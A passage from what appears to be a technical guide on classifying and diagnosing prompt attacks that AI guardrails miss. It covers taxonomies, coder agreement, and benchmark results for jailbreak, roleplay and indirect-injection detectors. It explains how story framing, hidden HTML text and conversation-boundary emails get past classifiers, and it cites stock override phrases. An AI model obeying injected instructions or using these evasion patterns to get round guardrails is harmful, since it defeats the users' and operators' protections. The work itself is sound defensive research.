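| 6 | A user leads a game character toward forbidden instructions over five harmless-looking messages | Direct jailbreak, roleplay, multi-turn staging | Multi-turn staging |
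| 7 | An encoded line on a web page tells an agent to send its hidden instructions to an outside address | Indirect injection, prompt leakage, tool abuse, obfuscation | Indirect injection |
| 8 | A user persuades a shop's bot to issue a refund for an order that never existed | Tool abuse | Tool abuse |

The last column of the tally shows what happens if tool abuse moves to the front of the order and nothing else changes.

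| Category | All labels | Single label | Single label, tool abuse first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Roleplay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect injection | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt leakage | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool abuse | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Obfuscation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-turn staging | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 8 |

With a single label per miss, the counts add up to the number of misses and are simple to chart, but they depend heavily on the order of the categories. For the same misses, indirect injection looks three times as common as tool abuse in one version and a third as common in the other. Obfuscation appears in neither, so a team that saw only those columns might conclude it had no problem with disguised text.

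Keeping every label avoids this, but the totals are easy to misread. Tool abuse has three misses and obfuscation has two, yet only four misses involve either, because case 7 has both labels. Percentages should use the number of misses as their denominator, and a note should explain that they will add up to more than 100%.

In its method for testing single-message jailbreaks, MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, argues that each attack should get only one category. Without that rule, it says, coders agree less and organisations can't compare their results reliably. The point about comparison has some merit, because two organisations using the same order at least get totals they can compare. But a single label may hide disagreement between coders more than it removes it. Two coders who disagree about whether case 7 is obfuscated will both write "indirect injection",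 so nobody will notice that they disagree.

It is safer to store all the labels and derive a single one only when a chart needs it. A program can do that at any time, but it can't recover labels that the coders never recorded. Computing recall for each category also requires coders to label the attacks that the guardrail caught, using the same rules.

### How other schemes divide the same attacks

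There is no standard way to sort these attacks. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier schemes containing 1,488 categories. Of these, 779 described how attackers build the text, and the other 709 described something else, such as the goal or the route of delivery. Most of the schemes mix categories of several kinds, as the seven categories here do.

Four other schemes show how much the categories depend on the question a scheme is meant to answer. Fomin groups malicious inputs into four families for training detectors. Zaratiana and colleagues define eleven attack strategies for their GLiGuard classifier. Giarrusso and colleagues group techniques into seven families. The security company Palo Alto Networks sorts attacks mainly by their impact, with separate lists for delivery and technique. This table gives the nearest match to our categories in each scheme.

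| Category | Fomin | Zaratiana and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | Harmful requests, jailbreaks | Jailbreak attempt, policy evasion, instruction override, social engineering | Privilege escalation, persuasion, goal conflict | Guardrail bypass |
| Roleplay | Part of jailbreaks | Roleplay bypass, hypothetical bypass | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | No separate category |
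| Indirect injection | Part of prompt injections | Part of prompt injection | No separate category | Indirect delivery |
| Prompt leakage | Extraction attacks | System prompt exfiltration | A task set for the attackers, not a technique | Part of information leakage |
| Tool abuse | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category | Direct function exploitation |
| Obfuscation | No separate category | Obfuscated attack | Encoding and obfuscation | Obfuscation |
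| Multi-turn staging | No separate category | Multi-step attack | Part of data poisoning | No separate category |

All four schemes cover attempts to get round safety rules, and three have a category for extracting hidden information. They differ most in how they treat tools and outside documents. Giarrusso and colleagues studied people typing to a chatbot, so their scheme has little need to cover either. Fomin's broad families suit a detector that only has to classify inputs as malicious or not, but they don't distinguish misses caused by encoded text from those caused by long conversations.

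GLiGuard's list of strategies is the closest to the seven categories, but its labels need careful interpretation. The classifier can return several strategies for one prompt, but its training labels came from GPT-4.1, which had to assign one strategy to each unsafe prompt, even a plain harmful request that used none. GLiGuard also classifies each prompt by itself, so it has to identify a "multi-step attack" from a single step.

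Palo Alto Networks separates the questions most carefully. Its scheme gives each attack an impact, a route (direct or indirect) and one or more techniques. The scheme also covers infrastructure attacks, such as making a model repeat an instruction 100,000 times to waste resources, which the seven categories leave to "other".

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks risks to LLM applications rather than guardrail misses. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 entries. Prompt injection comes first, and "hidden context exposure" and "excessive agency" are close to prompt leakage and tool abuse. Others, such as supply chain risks and misinformation, are problems with a whole application, so they don't count as misses by an input guardrail. The ranking also doesn't measure frequency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt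 Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners put prompt injection first although relatively few incidents are on record.

The seven categories also lose some detail that other schemes keep. Giarrusso and colleagues distinguish forms of persuasion ranging from flattery to threats, but here they all count as direct jailbreaks. A bigger loss is that the seven include no label for text formatted to look like a system message or a tool's result. Damianakis and Psounis found this trick in 35% of benchmark templates and in 76% of a sample from a competition where attackers faced working defences. Coders should at least record it in a note.

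### Checking the coders against each other

At least two coders should label the same misses without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they each decide whether 100 misses involve roleplay.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. Some of that agreement would happen even if they had labelled at random, and Cohen's kappa subtracts it. The formula is

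κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Coder A says yes 30% of the time and coder B 25%, so by chance both would say yes on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the misses and both would say no on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. Pe is therefore 0.60, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. For three or more coders, researchers often use a version called Fleiss' kappa, as *JailMeter* (2026) does for three people judging jailbreaks.

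*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) applies a common agreement scale to AI judges, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These bands are a convention and don't establish how much disagreement is acceptable for a particular decision.

Kappa is most useful for rare categories, where raw agreement can be high even if the coders seldom agree on which misses belong. Suppose that both coders find prompt leakage in 2 of the 100 misses, each finds it in 4 more that the other rejects, and they agree that the remaining 90 have none. Agreement is 92%, higher than before, but kappa is only 0.29. When coders keep all the labels, the evaluator should compute a separate kappa for each category, since one overall figure could hide a definition that coders apply inconsistently.

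The evaluator should compute kappa before the coders discuss their answers. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of web attacks, pairs of raters had kappas of 0.22 to 0.41 before a calibration round and 0.93 to 0.97 after it. The study warns that agreement reached by settling disputed cases is not the same as independent reliability. Discussion is still useful because it exposes unclear rules, which the coders can then rewrite and test on new misses, preferably with someone who didn't take part in the discussion.

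### Using a model as a coder

A language model can label thousands of attacks in the time a person takes to read a few dozen, and in some tests its labels closely match a person's. Damianakis and Psounis had a model label 8,663 records and quote the words behind each label. On a sample of 300, its classes matched the first author's with an F1 of 0.97. That is encouraging, but the only person it was compared with had helped design the scheme. One class also applies to nearly every record, which raises the score. On the benchmark templates, a coder that gave every record only that class would score about 0.68.

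Other results are much weaker. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 conversations from 91 successful attacks, without the target model's final reply, and asked which techniques were likely to make the attack work. GPT-5 named 22% of the technique families that people had labelled, and 26% when the prompt included the list of techniques. This was harder than ordinary labelling because GPT-5 had to predict which techniques would succeed, and later models may do better. GPT-5 was much better at detecting attacks than at classifying them, recognising 78% when it had the list and was asked only whether the user was attempting a jailbreak.

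Accuracy also depends on the category. Chang and colleagues tested four OpenAI models against human labels on 1,049 cases, 949 of them from a single benchmark, AgentDojo. The models' labels matched the human labels completely on properties that a program could settle by rule, such as whether the text was encoded. The models had more trouble deciding whether an attack was on the user's topic, partly because that depends on how broadly one defines the topic. Under the researchers' rule, booking a hotel and booking a flight are different topics, which a person would also need to be told.

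The choice of model also matters. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, people judged whether each attack had changed an agent's behaviour, and agreed with a kappa of 0.85. A committee of models reached a kappa of 0.92 against the human consensus, while GPT-4o-mini alone reached 0.53 and reported fewer compromised agents than people did. These judgements were about outcomes, and sorting attacks into categories could be easier or harder.

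Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because the models may share a bias, as *INFUSE* points out. If the guardrail is a language model, a coder from the same family may fail to read the same disguised text and leave the obfuscation label off the misses that should have it. The attack text can also contain instructions to its reader, and a model coder may follow them, as Biswas's LLM judge did. Some models also fail to return a label. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* computed agreement only on the 2,488 of 3,133 prompts for which all five judges gave a valid answer. If the excluded fifth were harder to judge, the published agreement is too high.

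A model coder should get the same context and definitions as a human coder, quote its evidence, and be allowed to answer "insufficient information". People should label a random sample, plus extra cases from the rare categories, without seeing the model's answers, and compute kappa between their labels and the model's for each category. They can then label the categories where the model does poorly and leave the rest to it.

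## Direct jailbreaks and roleplay

In both categories, the whole attack is in one user message, so a guardrail that reads the message has all the text it needs. It misses the attack because its training didn't include examples of similar wording, examples of similar harm, or practice at picking out a request from the story around it.

### Two opposite causes of a missed jailbreak

Some guardrails, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, mainly detect the style of an attack, for example an order to ignore earlier rules. Others, such as Llama Guard, mainly detect harmful content. A style detector tends to miss a jailbreak that resembles no known template. It can also miss a user who states a harmful request openly, because the user isn't trying to trick the model. A content detector usually catches that request but has more trouble when the user disguises it.

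The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes both kinds. They tested nine guardrails, some in two versions, against nine kinds of attack on two open models. GPT-4o rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. They measured false alarms with 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The table shows the share of attacks that four guardrails missed when they protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct and read only the user's message.

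| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 0% | 56.3% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| LLM-Fuzzer, which alters templates written by people | 0% | 68% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG, which adds a garbled string to a request | 8% | 39% | 2% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts | 42% | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the prompt | 94% | 46% | 6% | 7% |

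Prompt Guard missed none of the 1,000 prompts collected online, but it missed 94% of the prompts TAP generated, which follow no familiar template. Llama Guard missed more than half of the online prompts and did better than Prompt Guard only on TAP. The comparison is imperfect because TAP and LLM-Fuzzer adapt to the system they attack, so each guardrail faced different prompts.

The last two columns suggest that a single guardrail can learn to recognise both style and content. However, WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it decides, was among the slowest guardrails in the test.

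Professional language can also make an attack look unfamiliar. Young tested ten guardrails, which missed, on average, 87% of requests presented as corporate work and 74% of those presented as research. They missed only 8% to 24% of the plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, depending on the type of harm. The two disguised groups are small, with 28 and 47 prompts, and Young wrote both himself.

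Evidence for the opposite cause is less direct. Plain harmful requests fall outside Prompt Guard's current policy, and Wang and colleagues didn't test any in English. The nearest test, in *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), used 160 harmful requests with garbled strings added by GCG, which tunes the strings to a particular model. Prompt Guard caught 18% of the attacks tuned to ChatGLM3-6B and 60% of those tuned to Vicuna-7B. The underlying requests were the same, so the difference must come from the strings. Llama Guard 4, which also read the replies, had a narrower range of 62% to 76%.

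Content detectors can also miss plain requests if their training data left out that kind of harm. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that passed requests for help with gambling because its training data had no gambling category. The requests were also undisguised, so a style detector would have had nothing to find.

A guardrail that is good at catching jailbreaks won't necessarily catch other attacks. When Wang and colleagues tested the guardrails on 203 injection samples, they had only modest success at filtering them, although none followed the injected text instead of performing its safety check.

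### Fixed templates and rewritten attacks

GuardrailAgent looks for jailbreaks largely by comparing text with past attacks. It first compares each message with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts. If it finds no close match, it compares the message with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. A second check compares the model's reply with about 900 replies from earlier jailbreaks.

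Chang, Chu and colleagues report detection by attack type. In this table, an attack counts as caught if the guardrail flagged either the message or the reply (Prompt Guard reads only messages). The AutoDAN, TAP and PAIR attacks targeted Vicuna-7B.

| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 4 | GuardrailAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a fixed template | 100% | 49.0% | 100% |
| DevMode, a fixed template | 100% | 64.8% | 100% |
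| AutoDAN | 100% | 72.5% | 100% |
| WildJailbreak, a varied public collection | 43.8% | 54.0% | 87.5% |
| TAP | 33.1% | 55.6% | 82.5% |
| PAIR, a method similar to TAP | 33.1% | 61.9% | 76.9% |

Across the study's three models, GuardrailAgent caught 78% to 91% of TAP attacks and 70% to 77% of PAIR attacks. Its developers explain that attacks built from fixed templates vary little, so a new one closely resembles a stored one. TAP and PAIR keep rewriting the prompt, so their text varies much more.

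The perfect scores on AIM and DevMode partly reflect GuardrailAgent's memory of known attacks. Its stored prompts include Do Anything Now, a public collection that the paper also cites as the source of both templates. In a separate experiment, the developers started with no stored prompts and added each attack that the input check missed and the output check caught. The input check's detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. It reached nearly 100% on the fixed templates after a few examples but stayed much lower on TAP and PAIR.

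AIM and DevMode are also roleplay, since both tell the model to act as a character without restrictions. Roleplay attacks therefore vary in how hard they are to detect. A famous persona may be the easiest attack in a test set to catch, while an original story may be among the hardest.

Attacks with the same name can also vary in how hard they are to detect. Prompt Guard missed 42% of the AutoDAN prompts in Wang and colleagues' test but none of those in this one. Chang, Chu and colleagues note that their AutoDAN prompts for ChatGLM3-6B looked different but all gave the same instruction, to play the model in "Developer Mode".

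Comparing prompts with stored attacks can also cause false alarms. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, and the paper prints two examples. A request to play a software engineer suggesting a debugging exercise for interns matched a stored prompt about a coding mentor, and a request to play a guide planning a day in Rome matched a stored request for a travel itinerary. The stored prompts also look harmless in the printed extracts, so labelling errors in the collection may have caused these false alarms.

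The output check caught few of the jailbreaks that the input check missed. The developers tested this only on jailbreaks that had drawn harmful replies from ChatGLM3-6B. The input check missed 13.7% of these, and the output check caught 15.9% of those misses, so about 11.5% got past both. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% at the input and caught 13.7% of those at the output.

### Why a story lowers the score

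A classifier gives the whole message one score, and a story can lower that score in two ways.

The first is dilution. A 20-word request in a 600-word story makes up about 3% of the text, and the rest may be harmless description and dialogue. Zaratiana and colleagues suggested this explanation for GLiGuard's misses on long narratives. According to *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), TypeSafe acknowledges, without giving figures, that its AI judge, Jev, similarly becomes less accurate as irrelevant content is added.

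The second is resemblance to harmless fiction. People often ask language models for stories, and most of those requests are innocent. If the training data reflects this, the classifier learns to treat characters and plots as signs of harmless text.

Suppose a classifier puts the odds that a request is harmful at 9 to 1, or 90%, when it reads the request on its own. Suppose also that stories were ten times as common among the harmless texts in its training data as among the harmful ones. If the request is placed inside a story, and the classifier treats the request and the story as independent clues, it divides the odds by ten, to 0.9 to 1, or about 47%. With a threshold of 50%, the guardrail now passes a request that it would have blocked without the story.

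Training on many roleplay attacks can reverse the effect, so that a guardrail catches more roleplay but may also block more harmless fiction. Suppose a harmless request starts with 1 to 9 odds of being an attack, or 10%, and stories were ten times as common among attacks as among harmless requests in the training data. If the request is a story, its odds rise to 10 to 9, or about 53%, and the guardrail blocks it. Real classifiers don't follow this calculation exactly, but it explains why false alarms may increase.

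### What Reflect-Guard gained and lost

In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 8B on 1,000 examples to write a short analysis of each message before giving its verdict. The analysis is meant to identify any disguise, such as a fictional frame, and state whether the underlying request is harmful. GPT-4o-mini wrote the analyses used in training.

On WildGuardTest, which has 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts, the paper's error analysis reports 291 misses and 34 false alarms for the original model, compared with 103 misses and 142 false alarms for Reflect-Guard. The Reflect-Guard figures match the paper's results table, but the original model's figures don't. The recall and precision in the table imply that the original model had about 254 misses and 44 false alarms.

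The published rates also let us estimate which attacks each version missed. The middle column shows a version the researchers trained on the same 1,000 examples with verdicts only.

| | Original Llama Guard 3 | Trained on verdicts only | Reflect-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks missed | 166 | 53 | 27 |
| Plain harmful requests missed | 88 | 58 | 76 |
| All misses | 254 | 111 | 103 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 44 | 98 | 142 |

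Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on labelled examples. With the written analysis added, the model caught about 26 more disguised attacks, but it missed about 18 more plain ones and raised 44 more false alarms. Asking the original model to write an analysis, without further training, didn't help.

Reflect-Guard's analysis helped with the kind of attack it was designed for. Reflect-Guard caught 29 harmful prompts that both the original model and the verdict-only version had missed, and 27 of them used a disguise such as roleplay, an alternate reality or a professional persona. In one of these prompts, the user asks a "noir detective" for a thorough background check on someone and dismisses privacy rules as irrelevant to the story.

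Nearly all the extra false alarms were on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, which testers call hard benign examples. By a rough calculation, Reflect-Guard flagged about 28% of these, compared with 7% for the original model. One was a request for the model to act as an editor and review a controversial academic article, and another was a story about DEF CON, a hacking conference. The operator of a creative writing service would probably find the 28% rate unacceptable, even though overall recall rose from 66% to 86%.

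About three quarters of Reflect-Guard's remaining misses were plain requests. Lin and colleagues found 78 harmful prompts that all three versions missed, many about private information or social stereotypes. One was about how to see who a partner is texting. The researchers attribute these misses to a shortage of training examples for such harms, the same cause as in the gambling case.

The gains may be smaller on other data, because half of the training examples came from the training portion of the same collection as the test. The results also come from only one training run. On 282 jailbreaks from another source, Reflect-Guard missed five and the verdict-only version missed none. Four of the five had elaborate fictional or educational framings, such as a novelist writing a thriller about money laundering.

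### Roleplay among the misses of cloud platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the guardrails of three large cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing security products. It finished the tests before 10 March 2025, so the results don't cover later versions of the guardrails.

The team turned on every safety filter, chose the strictest settings and used the same language model on all three platforms. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks from JailbreakBench that had worked in earlier tests. The rows on types of miss use Unit 42's own classification.

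| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked at the input | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (92%) |
| Harmless prompts blocked at the input | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| Misses classified as roleplay | 42 | 10 | 7 |
| Misses classified as storytelling | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses classified as indirect requests | 7 | 1 | 2 |

At their strictest settings, Platforms 2 and 3 blocked almost the same number of jailbreaks, but Platform 3 raised more than twenty times as many false alarms. Mathematics questions triggered 95 of its 131.

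Roleplay accounts for 59 of the 71 classified misses, or 61 with storytelling included. (Platform 1 should have 58 misses if it blocked 65 of 123 prompts, but Unit 42 classified only 51.) This doesn't prove that roleplay was harder to detect than other attacks, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 123 prompts used roleplay. Platform 1's 42 roleplay misses would be a miss rate of 42% if there were 100 such prompts and 70% if there were 60. Young found that the prompts most of his ten guardrails got wrong were mainly roleplay and research requests, but this is also a share of errors rather than a miss rate.

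Five of Platform 1's 51 classified misses produced harmful replies, and none of the other platforms' misses did. When Unit 42 ran the jailbreaks with the input checks turned off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123. The three platforms' output checks stopped 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14.

Those output checks were tested differently from GuardrailAgent's, so their much better results are not directly comparable. Unit 42 gave them every harmful reply, including replies to attacks that an input check would have caught easily. GuardrailAgent's 15.9% covers only the attacks that its input check missed. Fourteen cases are also too few to rank the platforms.

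All six attacks that got past Platform 3's output check used roleplay. The only attack that got past Platform 2's output check was a plain request for a script to delete a computer's files, followed by a jumble of technical terms.

### Telling the two categories apart

The coding definitions settle most cases because they require roleplay to have a character or an invented world. A bare hypothetical, such as asking what someone would do if they wanted to break into a website, has neither, so it is a direct jailbreak. Some classifiers divide the categories differently. Zaratiana and colleagues, for example, group academic and hypothetical requests together, so an analyst can't copy their labels without checking them.

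Many misses carry both labels, and the analyst still has to find out whether the story caused the miss. One way is to run the guardrail with the same settings on three versions of the message: the harmful request by itself, the harmful request in its story, and a harmless request in the same story.

| Request alone | Request in the story | Harmless request in the story | Likely cause of the miss |
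|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | Missed | Passed | The story hides the harm |
| Missed | Missed | Passed | The guardrail doesn't recognise this kind of harm |
| Missed | Caught | Flagged | The guardrail looks for attack style and ignores the request |

In the second row, the miss keeps its roleplay label, but training the guardrail on more stories probably won't fix it. The third row applies when the original miss was the plain request and the test set also contains a roleplay version. The extra versions are only for diagnosis, so the analyst shouldn't count them as additional misses.

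The scores are worth recording as well as the verdicts. A fall from 0.95 to 0.10 when the story is added is strong evidence that the story matters, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 could come from any small change in wording. The analyst can separate dilution from the effect of fiction by putting the same request in a harmless non-fiction text of the same length. If the score falls just as far, length is the more likely cause.

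A second person needs to check the harmless version. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how models recognise harm and refuse, uses such pairs, placing a harmful and a harmless request in the same position in the same frame. No one independently checked its harmless requests, and one still contained the harmful request. If an analyst's test included such a text, a guardrail that correctly recognised the harm and flagged it would appear to be reacting to the story.

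## Indirect injection

A guardrail that checks for indirect injection may receive the full text of an attack but lack the facts needed to recognize it, such as who wrote a sentence and what the user asked for. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) gives the example "Delete all previous output". This is ordinary documentation in the manual for a disk utility, but it is an attack if someone has inserted it into a news article that an assistant retrieves.

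### From the user's question to the guardrail's verdict

Suppose an office assistant can search its user's email and send messages. The user asks what time Friday's party starts. The assistant finds an email from an address the user has never dealt with. The email gives the start time, then asks the reader to send the guest list to the caterer at a certain address.

The application first passes the email's text to a small classifier, which gives it a score of 0.03, below the threshold of 0.5, and labels it harmless. The main model then receives the question and the email together. It may answer the question and also send the guest list to a stranger.

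The low score is reasonable given what the classifier received. People write lines like that every day, and this one contains no order to ignore earlier instructions. The correct verdict also depends on the sender's address and the user's question, which the application had but didn't pass to the classifier.

| Who wrote the line | What the user asked for | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in a to-do list | "Do the tasks on my list" | Pass, because the user asked for the action |
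| A colleague organising the party | "What do I still need to do for Friday?" | Pass, because the assistant only has to report the task |
| A stranger, in an email | "What time does the party start?" | Block, because the user asked only for a time |

A classifier that reads only this line has to give it the same score in all three rows. At a threshold of 0.5 it gets the user's list and the colleague's note right and misses the stranger's email. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.02, the classifier catches the email but also flags the other two. Retraining doesn't solve the problem either, because the same text would appear in the training data with both labels.

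Most cases are easier than this. A classifier usually reads the whole document, so it can usually recognize a manual. Many attackers also openly order the model to disregard earlier instructions, which a classifier can detect from the text alone. The missing facts matter most when the attacker's wording would be normal in another context.

Even the user's request may not show whether an action is legitimate. Someone who tells an assistant to "deal with my inbox" has permitted a wide range of actions, which could include sending a guest list. The guardrail then has to rely on the sender's identity, which doesn't help much if the attacker has taken over a colleague's account.

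A guardrail can also miss an injection because it receives only part of the text that the model reads. Rai cites a web survey by Khodayari and colleagues that found about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% were in parts of the HTML that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. If an application gives the raw page to the model but only the visible text to the guardrail, the guardrail never receives those instructions.

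### How much the user's question helps

Rai built a detector, nokast-secureRAG, for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application fetches documents and gives them to a model along with the user's question. The detector is a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters. It reads the question and the document together, writes a short explanation, and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious.

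A larger model wrote the 5,233 question-and-document pairs that Rai used. Attacks appear only in the document. Another model, from a different family, labelled every pair without seeing the original label, and the two labels matched for 95% of the pairs. Rai trained his detector on pairs whose labels matched and tested it on 659 others, of which 311 were malicious, 342 safe and six suspicious. The existing guardrails received only the document, because they have no separate input for a question.

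| Detector | What it read | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | Question and document | 0.994 | 0.026 |
| The same model before training | Question and document | 0.116 | 0.059 |
| Prompt Guard 86M, first version | Document | 0.900 | 0.690 |
| Protect AI v2 | Document | 0.888 | 0.070 |
| Keyword rules | Document | 0.688 | 0.129 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Document | 0.437 | 0.459 |

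Prompt Guard's recall of 0.900 is of little use because the model also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless documents. The version tested still had the injection label that Meta later dropped. Llama Guard flagged a slightly larger share of harmless documents than of attacks, so it did no better than guessing. As in Fomin's tests, its harm policy is poorly suited to detecting injections.

Rai attributes Prompt Guard's false alarms to the missing question, but when he reran his own detector with the question removed or swapped, the results pointed to a different cause.

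| What nokast-secureRAG received | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The document and its own question | 0.994 | 0.026 |
| The document alone | 0.987 | 0.038 |
| The document and a question from another pair | 0.990 | 0.085 |
| The question alone | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without the question, Rai's detector missed about two more of the 311 attacks and falsely flagged about four more of the 342 safe pairs. With the document alone, which is all that Prompt Guard had, it flagged under 4% of harmless texts. Most of its lead over the other guardrails therefore can't come from the question. The lead more likely comes from its training data, which was produced by the same generator as the test.

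Supplying the wrong question was worse than supplying none, and more than tripled the false-positive rate. In a long conversation, the application would need to pass on the request that led to the retrieval, which may not be the user's latest message. Rai cites work by She and colleagues in which adding harmless retrieved documents changed Llama Guard's verdicts in about 8% to 11% of cases.

Rai also tested the hard cases separately, using 120 pairs of documents that share a sentence, which belongs in one document and is an attack in the other. His detector labelled both documents correctly in 75.0% of the pairs, compared with 54.2% for Protect AI's detector, 26.7% for Llama Guard, 17.5% for the keyword rules and 9.2% for Prompt Guard.

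Rai calls this the most direct evidence for his approach, but it has two weaknesses. Protect AI's detector got more than half the pairs right without being given the question, so the surrounding document must often reveal the answer. Rai doesn't report how his own detector does on these pairs without the question. The labels are also open to dispute. The second model disagreed with at least one label in roughly half of the pairs, and Rai scored the pairs using the labels of the model that wrote them.

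Rai tested his own system on synthetic English text, using attack templates that appear in both the training and test data. He hasn't tested it against attackers who adapt to it. Protect AI's score of 0.888 also looks high compared with the 8.0% of indirect injections it caught in Fomin's tests. Some of Rai's attacks use stock phrases about ignoring previous instructions, which a classifier of this kind should detect easily.

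On PoisonedRAG, a benchmark that Rai didn't create, nokast-secureRAG caught 0.7% of 300 attacks, down from 14.3% before its training. The attack documents contain false statements, such as the wrong number of episodes in a television season, but no instructions. Rai argues that such attacks are outside the detector's scope. Under the coding definitions here, they would go in "other" because an indirect injection needs an instruction. An operator worried about planted falsehoods also needs to check facts.

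### Email attacks that resemble ordinary scheduling

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) uses attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge run by Microsoft. Contestants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a particular message to a particular address. The data covers about 462,000 submissions in two phases.

Hashmi and colleagues split each attack into stages. The assistant has to retrieve the email, the email has to get past the defences, and the assistant has to call its email tool with the right destination and content. They report these outcomes.

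| Where the attack ended | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| The assistant never retrieved the email | 1.84% |
| The defences detected the email | 49.66% |
| The email got past the defences, but no tool call followed | 46.80% |
| The assistant called the tool with the wrong content | 0.71% |
| The assistant called the tool with the wrong destination | 0.27% |
| The attack fully succeeded | 0.72% |

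Nearly half of the submissions got past the defences, but only about one in 67 of those did everything the attacker wanted.

Hashmi and colleagues trained text classifiers to predict how far an attack would get. With training and test emails drawn at random from the same pool, the F1 was 0.167 for predicting full success and 0.527 for predicting a tool call. When they trained on the contest's first phase and tested on the second, those scores fell to zero and 0.077.

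The paper reports that later stages were easier to predict. Once the assistant had called the tool, the F1 for predicting a correct destination was 0.939 across phases, but the AUC was only 0.625, not far above chance. The high F1 probably means that most tool calls had the correct destination, so a classifier could score well by nearly always predicting a correct destination.

The researchers then read a sample of the errors in predicting full success on the second phase, though they don't give the sample's size. Half were near misses, in which the email showed clear signs of an attack but the attack did not fully succeed. A guardrail that flagged such an email would be right under any policy that covers attempts.

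Another 44% were missed conversation-boundary attacks, which exploit the point where one message ends and the next begins, so that the assistant may treat the attacker's text as a new message from its user. Many resembled a meeting confirmation, which a detector can easily mistake for normal scheduling if it receives the email and the conversation as one block of text. The application could identify which text came from the email because it inserted the email and can record exactly where it starts and stops.

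False alarms followed a related pattern. Hashmi and colleagues sampled the examples that their detector flagged in NotInject, a set of 339 hard benign texts containing words typical of attacks.

| Kind of harmless text | Share of sampled false alarms |
|---|---|
| Technical instructions | 30% |
| Discussion of security or software platforms | 26% |
| Words with both an innocent and a suspicious meaning | 20% |
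| Creative writing or roleplay | 16% |

In many of these texts, the writer discusses instructions or security without giving the assistant an order. A detector trained on two collections of injections flagged 65.2% of NotInject. After the researchers added some NotInject examples to the training data, it flagged 0.6% of the rest. Its F1 on BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections in emails, web pages, tables and code, fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. However, the 0.6% was measured on texts from the same collection as the added examples, so the detector could raise more false alarms on an operator's own documents.

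### Comparing the email with the request

Hashmi and colleagues also gave their detector some of the missing context by adding checks that compare the user's request with the retrieved email. For example, the checks look at whether the email asks for an action the user didn't request or introduces a new recipient. They set the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate on NotInject at about 2%.

| Measure | Without the checks | With the checks |
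|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 over five benchmarks | 0.348 | 0.406 |
| F1 on BIPIA | 0.183 | 0.732 |
| Recall on NVIDIA's injections against agents | 12.4% | 2.3% |

The checks improved results on BIPIA enough to raise the five-benchmark mean by 0.11 on their own. The mean rose by only 0.06, so results on the other four benchmarks must have fallen on average. The mean also varied considerably depending on which NotInject examples the researchers used for training.

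A small test of wording provides better evidence for the checks. In 500 attacks, the researchers replaced the target email address, the tool's name and the word "confirmation", which are specific to the contest. Recall fell from 0.824 to 0.554 for a detector that used only text and rules, but only from 0.928 to 0.916 for one that also used the attack stages and the checks. Changing the address doesn't affect a check for whether the recipient is new.

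Five published detectors did worse at thresholds chosen in the same way. Protect AI's v2 had the highest mean F1 of the five, 0.216, and none of them caught any of NVIDIA's 1,272 injections. An LLM judge built on GPT-4.1-mini caught 75% of those injections and flagged 1.5% of NotInject at its default threshold. It also had a higher mean F1 than the researchers' system, which they present as a cheaper option that can run locally.

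### Finding the missing fact

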